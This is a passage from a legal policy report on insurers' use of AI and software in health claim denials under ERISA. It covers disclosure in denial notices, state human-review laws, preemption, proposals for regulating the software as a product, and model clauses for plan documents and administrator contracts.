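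Suppose a tool gives a scan request a score of 62%, and the administrator sends every request below 75% to a physician. The physician reads an AI summary, opens the notes and denies the scan under a clinical guideline. Judging by the regulation's text alone, these are the likely answers:

| Record | Must the notice include or offer it? | Can the patient get it on request? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinical guideline | Yes | Yes |
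| The score of 62% | Probably not, because it is a result and not a rule | Probably |
| The AI summary | Probably not | Probably |
| The 75% threshold | Probably not, because it only sent the request to review | Arguable |
| The log of what the physician opened | No | Probably |
| The vendor's general accuracy tests | No | Doubtful, because they do not concern her claim |
| The tool's source code | Probably not | Doubtful |

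The answer for the threshold changes if the administrator denies every request that scores below 75%. The threshold is then a rule that the plan relied on, so it seems to count as a "protocol, or other similar criterion". If a plan argued that a model trained on past claims contains no written rule to disclose, the plan would also have no specific reason to put in the notice.

The log may be the most useful of these records for a patient who doubts that anyone read her file. An advocate should ask for it by name, since a clerk assembling a claim file might otherwise send only the medical records and letters.

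A plan can provide copies only of the records it has kept. If the system overwrites the score, or the vendor updates the model every month, nobody may be able to reconstruct what the physician saw. The ERISA Advisory Council recommended that plans preserve all documents relevant to a claim until they pay it, and for a minimum period after a final denial. It was responding to complaints that plans lose documents that patients and doctors send in. Plans should keep the tool's output, the records it used and the version of the model for the same period.

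### A letter that named PxDx

Randall Rentsch's case shows how an unexplained label in a denial letter can leave a patient unaware of how his claim was reviewed. According to Clarkson Law Firm's complaint, Cigna refused to cover a series of spinal injections for a herniated disk in his neck, calling them "not medically necessary". The first denial letter, in June 2016, allegedly indicated that PxDx had been used to review the claim. By October, charges for the first two rounds of injections had reached $5,014.80. Rentsch says he understood what Cigna was doing only when he read ProPublica's article, nearly seven years after that letter.

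By then it was too late to claim benefits or to sue under California law. The letter had given Rentsch too little information to act on, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California declined to excuse his delay because the letter had named PxDx. The judge wrote that Rentsch's lack of knowledge was, at best, due to "excusable neglect".

The benefits claim would have failed anyway, but Dababneh was able to continue with the same California claim that Rentsch lost. It is also unclear which of his denials the software produced, because Cigna's admission about PxDx concerns laboratory tests he had in 2016.

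A clear letter in 2016 would have told him that software had compared the codes on his bill with a list, and whether a doctor had read his records. He could then have sent his doctor's notes, appealed on the ground that nobody had considered them, or seen a lawyer in time. He might still have lost if his plan did not cover the injections.

### The Advisory Council's proposal

The ERISA Advisory Council recommended in December 2024 that the Labor Department require plans to disclose whether they used AI to make a benefit determination. It based the proposal on the right to a full and fair review and asked the department to consult interested groups about what else plans should disclose.

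The Council cited testimony and press reports as its rationale. According to these sources, AI denied claims in batches, without enough human supervision, as a way to save money; the criteria were unclear; and companies manipulated algorithms to reach certain levels of denials. The Council did not establish how common any of this was.

A yes-or-no answer would not directly address any of those concerns. A patient who reads that her plan used AI still does not know who supervised it, what criteria it applied or whether anyone adjusted it to deny more claims. The benefit would be mostly indirect, since lawyers and investigators could find the affected patients and compare their denials with others if every letter recorded the use of AI.

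The proposal's wording also leaves a large gap. An administrator whose software recommends a denial could answer "no" if a physician signs off, because the physician arguably made the determination. To close it, the department would have to cover software that scores, summarizes or recommends, as well as software that decides.

Charlotte Tschider, the law professor who advised the Council on AI, suggested that plans also disclose which inputs mattered in a denial. This is the better proposal, because a patient can dispute an input. A plan that uses a fixed rule can list the codes it compared. If it uses a language model, whose own explanation may be unreliable, the reviewer should state the facts she relied on.

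### Utah's approach

A few states require insurers to disclose their use of AI. According to KFF, Utah requires a company that uses AI for utilization review to disclose this to the public, the state insurance department, the doctors and hospitals in its network, and each enrollee.

Under Utah's rule, people can learn that AI is used before they receive a denial. Doctors can learn this too, and may write their requests more carefully if they know that software will read them first. But as KFF describes the rule, the company must disclose that it uses AI, so an enrollee would not necessarily learn whether a tool had scored her own request. The Council's proposal would give her that information, but only after the decision.

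ERISA would probably preempt such a law for self-funded plans. Two neighbors in Utah could therefore have cards from the same insurance company, but only the one in an insured plan would have a right to the notice. A self-funded employer can still ask its administrator to send the notice, which should cost little if the administrator already prepares one for its insured members.

### When nearly every claim involves software

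One objection is that "we used AI on your claim" is uninformative if the plan has to say it to almost everyone. If a plan issues 5,000 denials a year and software sorted, read or priced 4,900 of those claims, nearly every denial letter would carry the same sentence, and patients would learn to skip it.

The objection is right about that sentence, but not about disclosing what the software did. A clinician might read the patient's records in 1,500 of the 5,000 cases, and nobody in the other 3,500. A sentence telling patients whether anyone had read their records would let those in the larger group know that sending their notes might change the result.

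A disclosure rule limited to "AI" can also cover too little, since Cigna rejects even the word "algorithm" for PxDx. The rule should apply to any software that scored or summarized the claim, or that recommended or made the decision, whatever the company calls it.

### Trade secrets

Vendors have good reason to keep some details private. A competitor could copy a tool's code, and a billing company that knew the tool's settings could learn which phrases get a request approved.

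The regulation's disclosure provisions contain no exception for trade secrets. A patient rarely needs the AI's code or settings, but she does need the result for her claim, the facts behind it and the coverage rule the plan applied. Keeping that rule secret is much harder to justify than keeping the code or settings secret. If a plan requires six weeks of therapy before a scan and hides that requirement, the patient cannot show that she meets it. A doctor who learns the rule and documents the therapy accurately is not cheating.

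Courts can protect more sensitive material with confidentiality orders. The parties to the Cigna lawsuit agreed on terms for one, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *[Proposed] Stipulated Protective Order* (2025). The order in the nH Predict case protects the source code but not the records of the tool's design and use. An employer could similarly give patients the output for their own claims and let an auditor inspect the settings under a confidentiality agreement.

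### Notices that nobody reads

Longer notices could make matters worse. Witnesses from National Employee Benefits Administrators told the ERISA Advisory Council they believed that people who call about a denial usually haven't read the papers because the statements are too long. They suggested shorter statements or electronic summaries with links to the details. Brian King, a lawyer who litigates health claims, instead attributed the problem to insurers' financial interest in providing little information and making it hard to understand.

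Either explanation supports a shorter notice. More than half of the people in KFF's 2023 survey were unsure whether they could appeal a denial, so a new paragraph about AI should not push the appeal instructions onto the next page. Links can hold the technical details but should not replace the letter. One Council member opposed making electronic delivery the default because people are more likely to overlook electronic notices and do not all have the same access to them.

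A notice can also help people who never read it, because the doctor's billing staff, a relative or a patient advocate may read it. And if an administrator has to state what its reviewer did in each case, an auditor can compare that statement with the system's logs.

### A short denial notice

The ERISA Advisory Council asked the Labor Department to develop model notices, but remarked that no witness had proposed specific wording. For the back-pain scan, a notice might read:

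> We have not approved the MRI of your lower back that Dr. Lee requested on April 1. Your plan covers scans that are medically necessary (plan document, section 6.2). For back pain without warning signs, our imaging guideline calls for six weeks of physical therapy first. Your records show two weeks of therapy and no leg weakness. A physician board-certified in radiology read your doctor's notes and made this decision. Software had already compared the request with the guideline and reported that it did not qualify, but the physician saw that report only after recording a first opinion. If you have had more therapy, or have weakness or numbness in a leg, your doctor can send us notes that show it. Either could meet the guideline. You can get free copies of the guideline, the software's report, the record of the physician's review and everything else in your claim file by calling 555-0100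 or writing to the address below. You can appeal within 180 days of receiving this letter. Someone new will decide within 30 days, after consulting a different health professional. If waiting could endanger your health, you can call us and we will answer within 72 hours. If we deny your appeal, you can ask for an independent review, and you have the right to sue under section 502(a) of ERISA.

The notice is under 300 words, though a plan would have to add anything else the Affordable Care Act rules require. It gives the physician's qualification so that the patient can object if, for example, a foot surgeon reviewed her spine claim. It leaves out the physician's name because some reviewers may fear harassment, but the plan can provide it on request.

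Where the plan lets software issue a denial alone, the notice should be just as direct:

> Software denied this claim because our records show that your coverage ended on May 31, before your visit on June 9. No person has reviewed it. If the date is wrong, you can call us and an examiner will check it.

An accurate notice for the kind of batch denial the Cigna patients allege would have to read: "A doctor approved this denial along with others and did not open your records." Few companies would want to send that letter, which gives them a reason to change the process.

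The main danger is that "a physician read your doctor's notes" becomes standard text on every denial. The administrator should set up its system to include the sentence only when the log shows that the physician opened the notes before deciding.

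## State and Medicare human-review rules, and their reach into employer plans

State law increasingly requires insurers to have physicians decide medical denials, though self-funded plans that do this usually do so by choice. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a summary by a health plan conference organizer, reports that seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, joining at least six with earlier laws. Most of the laws require a licensed professional to make any denial for lack of medical necessity. They have little direct effect on most workers with employer coverage, because ERISA prevents states from applying insurance law to self-funded plans.

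### The main state laws

The first state laws, in California and Illinois, took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* (2024) and LegiScan's *IL HB2472* (2024). Arizona and Texas passed laws later in 2025. Georgia's followed in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *GA SB444* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) describes Colorado's law, and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes recent laws in Iowa, Utah and Washington.

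| Law | Who must decide a denial | Denials covered | Limit on relying on software | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Medical necessity, before, during or after care | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | January 1, 2025 |
| Illinois HB 2472 | A clinician in the same or a similar specialty | Medical necessity | Software may approve or refer, but not deny | January 1, 2025 |
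| Texas SB 815 | Not stated in the new section | Medical necessity or appropriateness, and experimental treatment | Software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or health professional | Medical necessity, in prior authorization | No sole reliance | June 11, 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Medical necessity, in prior authorization and claims | No sole reliance on any other source | After June 30, 2026 |
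| Iowa HF 2635 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Medical necessity, in prior authorization | No sole reliance | July 1, 2026 |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | A competent licensed clinician must review and approve it | Medical necessity | No sole reliance | January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | A person, in a review that includes a clinical peer | Adverse determinations in utilization review | No denial before that review | January 1, 2027 |
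| Utah SB 319 | A person using independent medical judgment | Medical necessity, in prior authorization | No sole reliance on any other source | January 1, 2027 |

California's law is the most detailed of the five compared below. The version in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" (*California SB 1120*, 2024), so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its process is neither AI nor an algorithm. The professional must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances when deciding. The software may not base its result solely on data about a group, so a program could not set the length of a nursing stay just by averaging similar patients' stays.

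SB 1120 also forbids software to "delay" care on grounds of medical necessity. If a program approves most scan requests at once and sends the rest to a physician who takes three days, a patient in the second group could argue that the software delayed her scan. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the ban without resolving whether such routing counts as delay. If the state decided that it did, insurers would have a reason to stop automating approvals, and patients would wait longer.

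Illinois avoids the problem through *Public Act 103-0656*, which expressly lets an accredited program approve care or refer a case to a clinician for a possible denial. Only a "clinical peer" may then refuse the care as medically unnecessary. A clinical peer works in the same profession, and the same or a similar specialty, as the person who typically manages the patient's condition. A foot surgeon could not refuse a spinal operation, which is the kind of mismatch that witnesses described to the ERISA Advisory Council.

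The Illinois act also requires board-certified physicians to set all the criteria that an automated process uses and to check that its results match the criteria. If a score threshold counts as a criterion, physicians would have to choose it. That would partly address the concern that a company like EviCore can increase denials by adjusting its algorithm.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually, use "independent medical judgment" and not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". It does not mention AI, although the Legislature had earlier considered a flat ban on using AI for denials that involve medical judgment, including denials of experimental treatment. The enacted wording is narrower because it covers only medical necessity, but broader because it applies to recommendations from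 any source. A medical director who adopts a nurse's recommendation without considering the case would therefore break the law too. The duty to review each denial individually also seems to rule out denying 50 claims with one click.

Texas took a different approach in SB 815, which forbids a company that reviews care from using an automated decision system to make a denial "wholly or partly". It is unclear whether a program that only recommends a denial partly makes it. An earlier text, *S.B. No. 815*, would have forbidden such systems even to recommend a denial or assist with one. Lawmakers removed those words, so an administrator can argue that recommendations are now legal. The state could reply that the final law's definition of an automated decision system still includes systems that merely suggest or recommend.

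Texas may be better equipped than other states to find out what reviewers do. Its insurance commissioner can audit and inspect a reviewing company's use of these systems "at any time", without waiting for a patient to complain. An auditor who asked for system logs could see how long physicians kept files open. But the law exempts tools used for administrative support or fraud detection, and a company could try to claim that a disputed tool serves one of those purposes.

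Georgia's law is the loosest of the five. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* bars software from issuing a denial to a patient until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates". The peer does not have to make the decision, but the software may not "supersede" the peer's judgment. The text does not require a licensed provider to approve every denial, although RISE summarizes it that way.

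### How much review the laws require

Daniel Schwarcz criticizes most state bills for requiring a human to sign off on AI's proposals without specifying what that involves. Of these laws, Georgia's fits his criticism best, because a physician could "participate" in a review by answering one question. Colorado's wording is a little firmer because it requires a competent professional's "review and approval" of a medical necessity denial, but that phrase does not specify what the professional has to read.

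California and Washington specify in more detail what the reviewer must consider. Arizona and Utah require independent medical judgment, which addresses the risk that a reviewer will simply agree with the software. But the laws in California, Arizona, Texas and Georgia do not set a minimum time for a review, and a regulator would have to infer from the circumstances whether the reviewer had exercised any judgment.

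Suppose software recommends refusing a back scan and shows a physician a one-paragraph summary, which the physician reads and agrees with in 30 seconds. In California, a regulator could find that the physician did not consider the patient's history or circumstances. In Arizona, the outcome would depend on whether the physician formed an independent view, which would be difficult to prove either way. In Georgia, the physician has arguably participated in the decision, so the denial may be legal.

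Requiring reviewers to open the clinical notes and record the facts behind each decision would be better than requiring them to spend at least five minutes on each case. A five-minute minimum would be easier to enforce, but it would waste time on simple cases and encourage reviewers to aim for five minutes on hard ones. The documentation rule would still give the regulator something to inspect.

Insurers in Washington State must report each year what percentage of their prior authorization denials AI "aided", according to National Law Review. If insurers use AI to sort every request, this figure will approach 100% and reveal little about AI's role in denials. The share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject would be more useful.

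Public descriptions of these laws can also overstate their requirements. In Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), the sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, says that only physicians should have the power to deny care. Her law also allows other licensed health professionals to deny care within their scope of practice.

### Denials outside the state laws

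Most of these laws apply only to judgments about medical necessity. KFF notes that they do not necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as whether a plan excludes a service. In Iowa, Utah and Washington, the human-review rules in the table also apply only to prior authorization. An insurer there could use a process like PxDx to deny a claim after care without breaking those rules, though other state rules might apply.

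Some legislatures have begun to address payment reductions. RISE describes two laws on downcoding, which means paying a bill as if it were for a cheaper service. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding a claim solely on the basis of AI, without review by a health professional. An Illinois law that takes effect in 2028 requires a person to review every downcoding decision against the American Medical Association's billing guidelines. If an insurer cut its payment for an MRI from $900 to $400 by changing the code, these laws could require a person to check the change even if nobody disputed that the patient needed the scan.

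Regulators in states without such laws can still ask insurers about their AI systems. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the NAIC. According to KFF, the bulletin says that AI-supported decisions must comply with existing insurance law and that regulators may request test results and audits of AI systems, including those that insurers buy from vendors. It does not require a person to make any particular decision.

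### Medicare Advantage and the insurers' pledge

Two federal rules for Medicare Advantage plans resemble the state laws. According to KFF, a plan may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. Regulators issued the rules in 2023 and added guidance in 2024.

Under the individual-circumstances rule, a plan may use software that predicts a 14-day nursing stay, but it may not stop paying on day 14 just because of the prediction. The plan has to consider whether the patient can walk, whether her wound has healed and what help she has at home.

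The professional-review rule requires someone with clinical training to see the denial, but as KFF describes it, the rule does not specify how closely that person must examine it. Medicare's WISeR trial also requires clinicians to review denials, and doctors in the trial still received denials that contradicted their patients' charts.

According to RISE, the Medicare Advantage rules gave states a template. Federal regulators have since stopped adding to those rules. In 2024 they proposed rules on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not adopt the proposal. The existing rules do not apply to an employer's plan for its workers. They are still useful to employers, because many large administrators also run Medicare Advantage plans and already have staff and procedures for individual review. If such an administrator says it cannot provide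 individual review for an employer's plan, the employer can ask how it does so for Medicare.

KFF reports that in 2025 many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues. Because the pledge is voluntary, ERISA does not prevent an insurer from honoring it when administering a self-funded plan, so the pledge could help workers whom state laws do not protect.

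The pledge has three weaknesses. It covers only prior authorization, so it would not affect a process like PxDx that denies bills after treatment. It promises review by a professional, but a company might count a quick approval of the software's answer as review. And a worker probably could not enforce it, because it is a public statement by the industry and not a term of her plan. An employer should ask its administrator whether it made the pledge, whether it applies the pledge to self-funded customers, and what its reviewers do to comply.

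### How ERISA displaces state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. ERISA's preemption provision, section 514, has three parts that courts apply in order:

1. ERISA displaces state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan.
2. It saves state laws that regulate insurance, even if they relate to a plan.
3. It forbids states to treat a self-funded plan as an insurer in order to apply those saved laws to it.

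"Relate to" could cover almost any law, since even a city's rent laws affect what a plan pays for its office. Courts therefore ask whether a law refers to ERISA plans or has an impermissible connection with them. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld an Arkansas law that required pharmacy benefit managers to pay pharmacies at least what the pharmacies had paid for a drug. The law could raise plans' costs, but it did not force plans to offer particular benefits or operate in a particular way.

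A human-review law goes further than the Arkansas law because it determines who may refuse a claim. Miller & Chevalier's *The ERISA Edit* (2024) argues that this makes California's SB 1120 vulnerable. It cites *Bristol SL Holdings v. Cigna* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court called advance authorization of treatment a "central matter of plan administration". On that reasoning, SB 1120 relates to employer plans and is preempted unless the second part of section 514 saves it.

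*Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002) suggests that states can require human review of denials in insured employer plans. Debra Moran belonged to an HMO through her husband's employer and wanted a shoulder operation that the HMO considered unnecessary. Illinois law required the HMO to accept an independent physician's opinion in such disputes. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that ERISA did not displace the state law, because the law regulated insurance. If a state can require an outside physician to settle a dispute about medical necessity, it should also be able to require an insurer's own physician to make the first denial.

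The Illinois law and a human-review law both determine whose medical judgment decides coverage under a policy that the insurer sells. This similarity weakens the insurer's best reply, which is that the Illinois law dealt with a dispute after the HMO had refused care, while a human-review law controls how an insurer handles every proposed denial. Judge Drozd also treated a California law on who may deny care as insurance regulation when he rejected Cigna's argument that ERISA expressly preempted the patients' claim. *Bristol* supports the insurer less than it first appears to, because it concerned claims under general state law, not a statute aimed at insurers.

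The third part of section 514 produces the opposite result for self-funded plans. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), a company's self-funded plan paid to treat an employee's daughter after a car accident. The plan sought repayment from the money she recovered from the driver, but a Pennsylvania law prohibited this. The Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not apply its law to the plan, though the state could have applied it to an insurer covering the same family.

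Miller & Chevalier also cites a Ninth Circuit ruling, *Hewlett-Packard Co. v. Barnes* (1978), which held that ERISA preempted the California health plan law that SB 1120 later amended. In a 1996 opinion, the Labor Department agreed that California could not use that law to regulate self-funded plans. It added that the state could reach insured plans only by regulating their insurers and insurance contracts. The firm's argument for preemption is therefore strong for self-funded plans and much weaker for insured ones.

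State law can apply to an insured plan without giving the worker strong grounds to sue. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila*, the Supreme Court held that patients could not use a Texas statute to seek damages for coverage denials, because the only remedies available were those in ERISA. A worker whose insurer breaks a human-review law may therefore have to rely mainly on the state regulator. California's regulator can impose a penalty for each violation, but the money goes to the state, not toward her scan. The Cigna patients have so far been able to seek an order under California's competition law, which may be another route.

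### Two workers with the same administrator

Maria and Paul live in Los Angeles, have the same back pain, and carry cards with the same insurance company's name. Maria works for a small firm that buys an insurance policy, while Paul works for a national retailer whose self-funded plan hires the insurer only to administer claims. Their doctors request the same MRI, and software recommends refusing both requests.

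California's SB 1120 relates to Maria's employee benefit plan, but ERISA does not preempt it because it regulates insurance. California can therefore tell the company, as her insurer, how to decide her request. The law also relates to Paul's plan, but his employer, the retailer, pays the claims. ERISA bars California from treating the retailer's plan as an insurer, so SB 1120 does not protect him.

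| | Maria (insured plan) | Paul (self-funded plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may deny the scan as medically unnecessary | A licensed physician or competent health professional | No rule requires a clinician for the first denial, unless the plan does |
| Time limit for a non-urgent request | Five business days after the insurer receives the information it needs | 15 days, with a possible extension |
| What her or his doctor learns about the reviewer | The responsible professional's name and direct telephone number | No automatic right to a name |
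| Who enforces the human-review rule | California's regulator | Nobody, unless the plan promises human review |

The company may have the same physicians review both requests, because running two systems can cost more than running one. But Paul cannot count on that, and his employer could choose a cheaper service that uses fewer physicians. He would still have ERISA's other protections, including a fresh appeal and his employer's duty of prudence.

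The different treatment is hard to justify from the patients' point of view, since they need the same scan and face the same software. ERISA's defenders have a better argument from the employer's side, because the retailer may have workers in all 50 states and want to give them the same benefits under the same procedures. Illinois requires a clinical peer, while Arizona requires the medical director. According to a bill summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025), a director who refuses prior authorization must also hold an Arizona medical license. A spine specialist licensed only in Illinois could therefore be the right person to deny a request there but have no authority to deny one in Arizona.

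Congress or the Labor Department could set a strong uniform rule by requiring a qualified person to decide medical denials in every plan. The retailer would then have one procedure to follow. Since neither has done so, ERISA currently blocks the state rule for Paul without replacing it.

### Rules for the administrator instead of the plan

Illinois has tried to avoid the problem by regulating the company that reviews claims. Its law exempts self-insured ERISA plans from the section containing the clinical-peer rule, but not the companies that review care for those plans. If the courts accepted that distinction, an administrator handling Paul's claim in Illinois would need a clinical peer to deny it, even though his employer's plan would be exempt.

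An administrator is a separate business, and *Rutledge* gives the state some support because it allowed Arkansas to regulate pharmacy benefit managers that served ERISA plans. But Arkansas regulated what those companies paid pharmacies, while Illinois would control how an administrator decides a worker's claim, which is part of what the employer hired it to do. A plan can act only through people and companies, so a rule about who may deny its claims is hard to separate from a rule about the plan itself.

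ERISA probably preempts the Illinois provision for self-funded plans. KFF also expects ERISA to preempt state AI laws that relate to claims review, but notes that courts are still deciding how far state pharmacy benefit laws can go. Because of this uncertainty, an employer with workers in Illinois has reason to ask whether its administrator follows the clinical-peer rule for everyone there or only for people in insured plans.

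Federal civil rights rules are more likely to apply to the administrator, because ERISA does not displace other federal laws. The California Department of Insurance says that section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in all of a health insurer's operations if any part of the company receives federal financial assistance. The department cites 2024 federal regulations that require such companies to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools used in prior authorization and medical necessity decisions. If an insurer sells subsidized coverage, those duties could also apply to software it uses for Paul's claim. He could then argue discrimination if the software treated disabled patients worse, but the rules would not require a person to decide his request.

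### Regulating the software as a product

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, proposes a way around ERISA in an article due to appear in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2027. She wants states to regulate coverage software as a product, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates high-risk medical devices. Monahan (2026) explains in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* that the duties would fall on the vendor that supplies the software, not on the health plan that uses it.

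A vendor would have to show that its tool worked before anyone could use it, keep monitoring it afterwards, and disclose enough for patients to appeal. New state offices staffed by data scientists, biostatisticians, health services researchers and civil rights lawyers would enforce the law. Oliva considers insurance commissioners poorly suited to evaluating complex AI systems. Patients could also sue vendors that broke the rules.

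The argument against preemption is that ERISA has never exempted plans from laws that apply to products generally. If a plan buys an elevator for its office, the elevator must meet the state's safety code. Oliva argues that states already regulate software that plan administrators use, as well as pharmacies and doctors, and that coverage software is no different. Amy Monahan, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the proposal "extremely clever".

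The comparison with ordinary product safety is imperfect. An elevator code protects everyone who uses an elevator and has nothing to do with benefits. Oliva's law would apply to software because it helps decide benefits, so a judge could see the law as, in effect, regulating a central part of plan administration. Oliva acknowledges that preemption law is notoriously uncertain and that courts might interpret it broadly, but she claims her approach would be easier to defend than the alternatives.

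Monahan also says the law would remain useful if courts exempted self-insured employer plans, because it would still apply to government and church plans, insured employer plans, Medicaid managed care and Medicare Advantage. Its application to Medicare Advantage is doubtful, because the Medicare Act has its own preemption rule. Judge Tunheim relied on the act to dismiss most of the claims against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, and a vendor could cite it against a state that refused to approve such a tool.

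Another difficulty is identifying the vendor. Cigna uses PxDx internally and owns EviCore, while nH Predict belongs to a UnitedHealth subsidiary. If the law applied only to companies that sell software, insurers could avoid it by building their own. If it also applied to tools insurers build for themselves, it would look more like regulation of claims decisions, and the preemption argument would weaken.

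Insurers and vendors may also object that testing requirements would discourage innovation. Oliva replies that a requirement has succeeded if it keeps an unsound tool off the market. That is convincing for unsound tools, but the cost of approval could also keep out a small company with a good one. Large insurers could more easily afford approval, so the rule might strengthen the companies that patients already distrust.

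Product regulation alone would not put a person in charge of denials. An administrator could still let a state-approved tool refuse claims on its own. But the tests would give employers evidence they now lack about how often a tool makes mistakes and which patients it affects. An employer could use the results whether or not it kept human reviewers.

### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

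The Trump administration's efforts to limit state AI regulation could affect the human-review laws even for insured plans. Republicans in Congress first tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget law. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended withholding AI-related federal funding from states with "burdensome" rules, according to KFF.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order also proposed restricting some federal funding, with exceptions for certain laws, such as those protecting children. Carmel Shachar, a health law scholar at Harvard, told KFF Health News that the order might be unconstitutional because the power to displace state law generally belongs to Congress. She noted that Congress had twice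 considered barring states from regulating AI and had not done so.

The administration then went back to Congress with its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommends a national standard that would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. The standard would keep general state laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud, but the framework has few details and nothing specific to health insurance. When KFF reviewed the framework in May 2026, it was still a set of recommendations for legislation, and KFF considered it unclear whether state rules on claims review would survive.

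AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, has called for a "comprehensive federal AI policy framework". Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, said that dealing with conflicting state and federal rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. A single federal rule would address that complaint, but only if Congress replaced the state protections instead of just removing them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who worked on the state's AI law, doubts that Congress would replace them and described the present choice as state regulation or none.

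The executive order has not stopped the states, because all seven of the 2026 laws that RISE counts came after it. Some state laws might also survive a federal law against state AI regulation. Arizona's rule would be hard to challenge as an AI law because it never mentions AI and applies equally to a nurse's recommendation. Texas's SB 815 is more vulnerable because it restricts automated systems directly. Oliva's proposal would be even more vulnerable because it regulates the companies that make the software, which is the feature meant to protect it from ERISA.

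The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 also protects state insurance laws, because a federal statute does not normally override them unless it specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still override the human-review laws by mentioning insurance in an AI statute. Maria could then lose her right to have a professional decide her scan request. Paul's position would stay the same, because California's law never applied to his plan and a federal ban on state AI laws would not stop his employer from choosing to require human review.

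## Writing the requirement into plan documents and vendor contracts

California cannot require Paul's employer to have a physician decide his scan request, but the employer can adopt that requirement itself. It should write the requirement into the plan document, which members can enforce, and into the administrative services agreement, its contract with the claims administrator.

### What to promise members

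The plan document needs only a sentence or two on who decides, such as "A licensed physician who has read your medical records will decide any denial based on medical judgment." This language has to be in the plan itself. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California treated Cigna's coverage policy as a guideline rather than a plan term, so patients may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in an administrator's manual.

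Whoever breaks such a promise can be liable even if the denial was correct. Lathrop GPM, a law firm that advises administrators, warns that if plan documents promise a decision by a qualified person, using AI to make that decision can itself be a fiduciary breach, even if the AI is accurate. If a plan rightly excludes a patient's scan, she might not get it paid for, but she could ask a court to change the process. In *Hill v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (2005), which the judge in the Cigna case followed, the Sixth Circuit let participants seek an order changing how an administrator handled all of a program's emergency claims.

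Operating details belong in the vendor contract because members can enforce every detail in the plan document. If the plan document promised 15 minutes of review, a physician who resolved an easy case in ten would break the promise. The contract can instead set 15 minutes as an average, used to determine how many reviewers the administrator employs.

The employer should agree on the contract terms with the administrator before it amends the plan. Otherwise it may promise members a physician's decision that the contract does not require the administrator to provide.

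### A weak clause and an enforceable one

A weak contract might include the clause "A human will be involved in any denial made using AI." An employee could satisfy it by releasing a batch of denial letters. The clause may not cover a process like PxDx, since Cigna denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It also doesn't require any record, so the employer could not tell whether the administrator had complied.

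An enforceable clause would specify the work the person must do:

> The Administrator will not deny or reduce a benefit on the basis of medical judgment until a Qualified Reviewer has read the clinical records and the relevant plan terms, decided the claim, and recorded the decision with the facts about the patient that support it. The Qualified Reviewer will record a first decision before seeing any score, recommendation or draft letter produced by Software. A trained claims examiner will decide every other denial, except those listed in Schedule A. "Software" means any program that sorts, scores, summarizes, recommends or decides claims, whatever the Administrator calls it. If the Administrator breaches this section, it will have the required person decide the claim again within five business days, at its own expense, and will tell the member the result.

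Schedule A would list the denials that software may issue alone. A person would review every other denial, so the administrator could not avoid review by relabeling a denial as "administrative". The clause's last sentence matters most to patients because it lets them get a proper decision without suing.

Fisher Phillips' *How Your PBM's AI Use Can Impact Your Health Plan* (2026), a law firm's advice on contracts with pharmacy benefit managers, proposes a stricter ban, under which AI could not "make or materially influence" denials, medical necessity reviews or pricing decisions. The wording would cover a routing threshold like EviCore's, but also a summary that helps a physician find the right page, since a useful summary influences the decision. Many administrators would refuse the clause, and others might sign it and read "materially" as narrowly as they could. Requiring the reviewer to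 decide before seeing the AI's recommendation gives patients much of the same protection and is easier to check.

### The supporting terms

The main clause depends on other terms that govern who the reviewers are, how the administrator treats them and what records it keeps.

| Subject | Weak wording | Enforceable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | "Appropriate clinical staff" | A licensed physician "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved", in the same or a similar specialty for surgery, cancer and mental health care |
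| Power to overrule | Reviewers "may use their judgment" | A reviewer can approve any claim without a supervisor's permission |
| Pay and quotas | No bonuses for denials | No pay, rating, discipline or quota based on denials or on agreement with the software, and no quota that allows less than the agreed average time |
| Model changes | The administrator "may update its tools" | 60 days' notice of any change to a model, rule or threshold that affects denials, with test results on the plan's past claims |
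| Logs | "Reasonable records" | The software's output and version, what the reviewer opened and when, and the decision, all kept for ten years |
| Audits | At the administrator's discretion | The employer's auditor can choose a random sample of denials each year and see the full file and log for each |
| Subcontractors | "Reputable vendors" | Every term binds any company that reviews the plan's claims, and the administrator is liable for that company's breaches |

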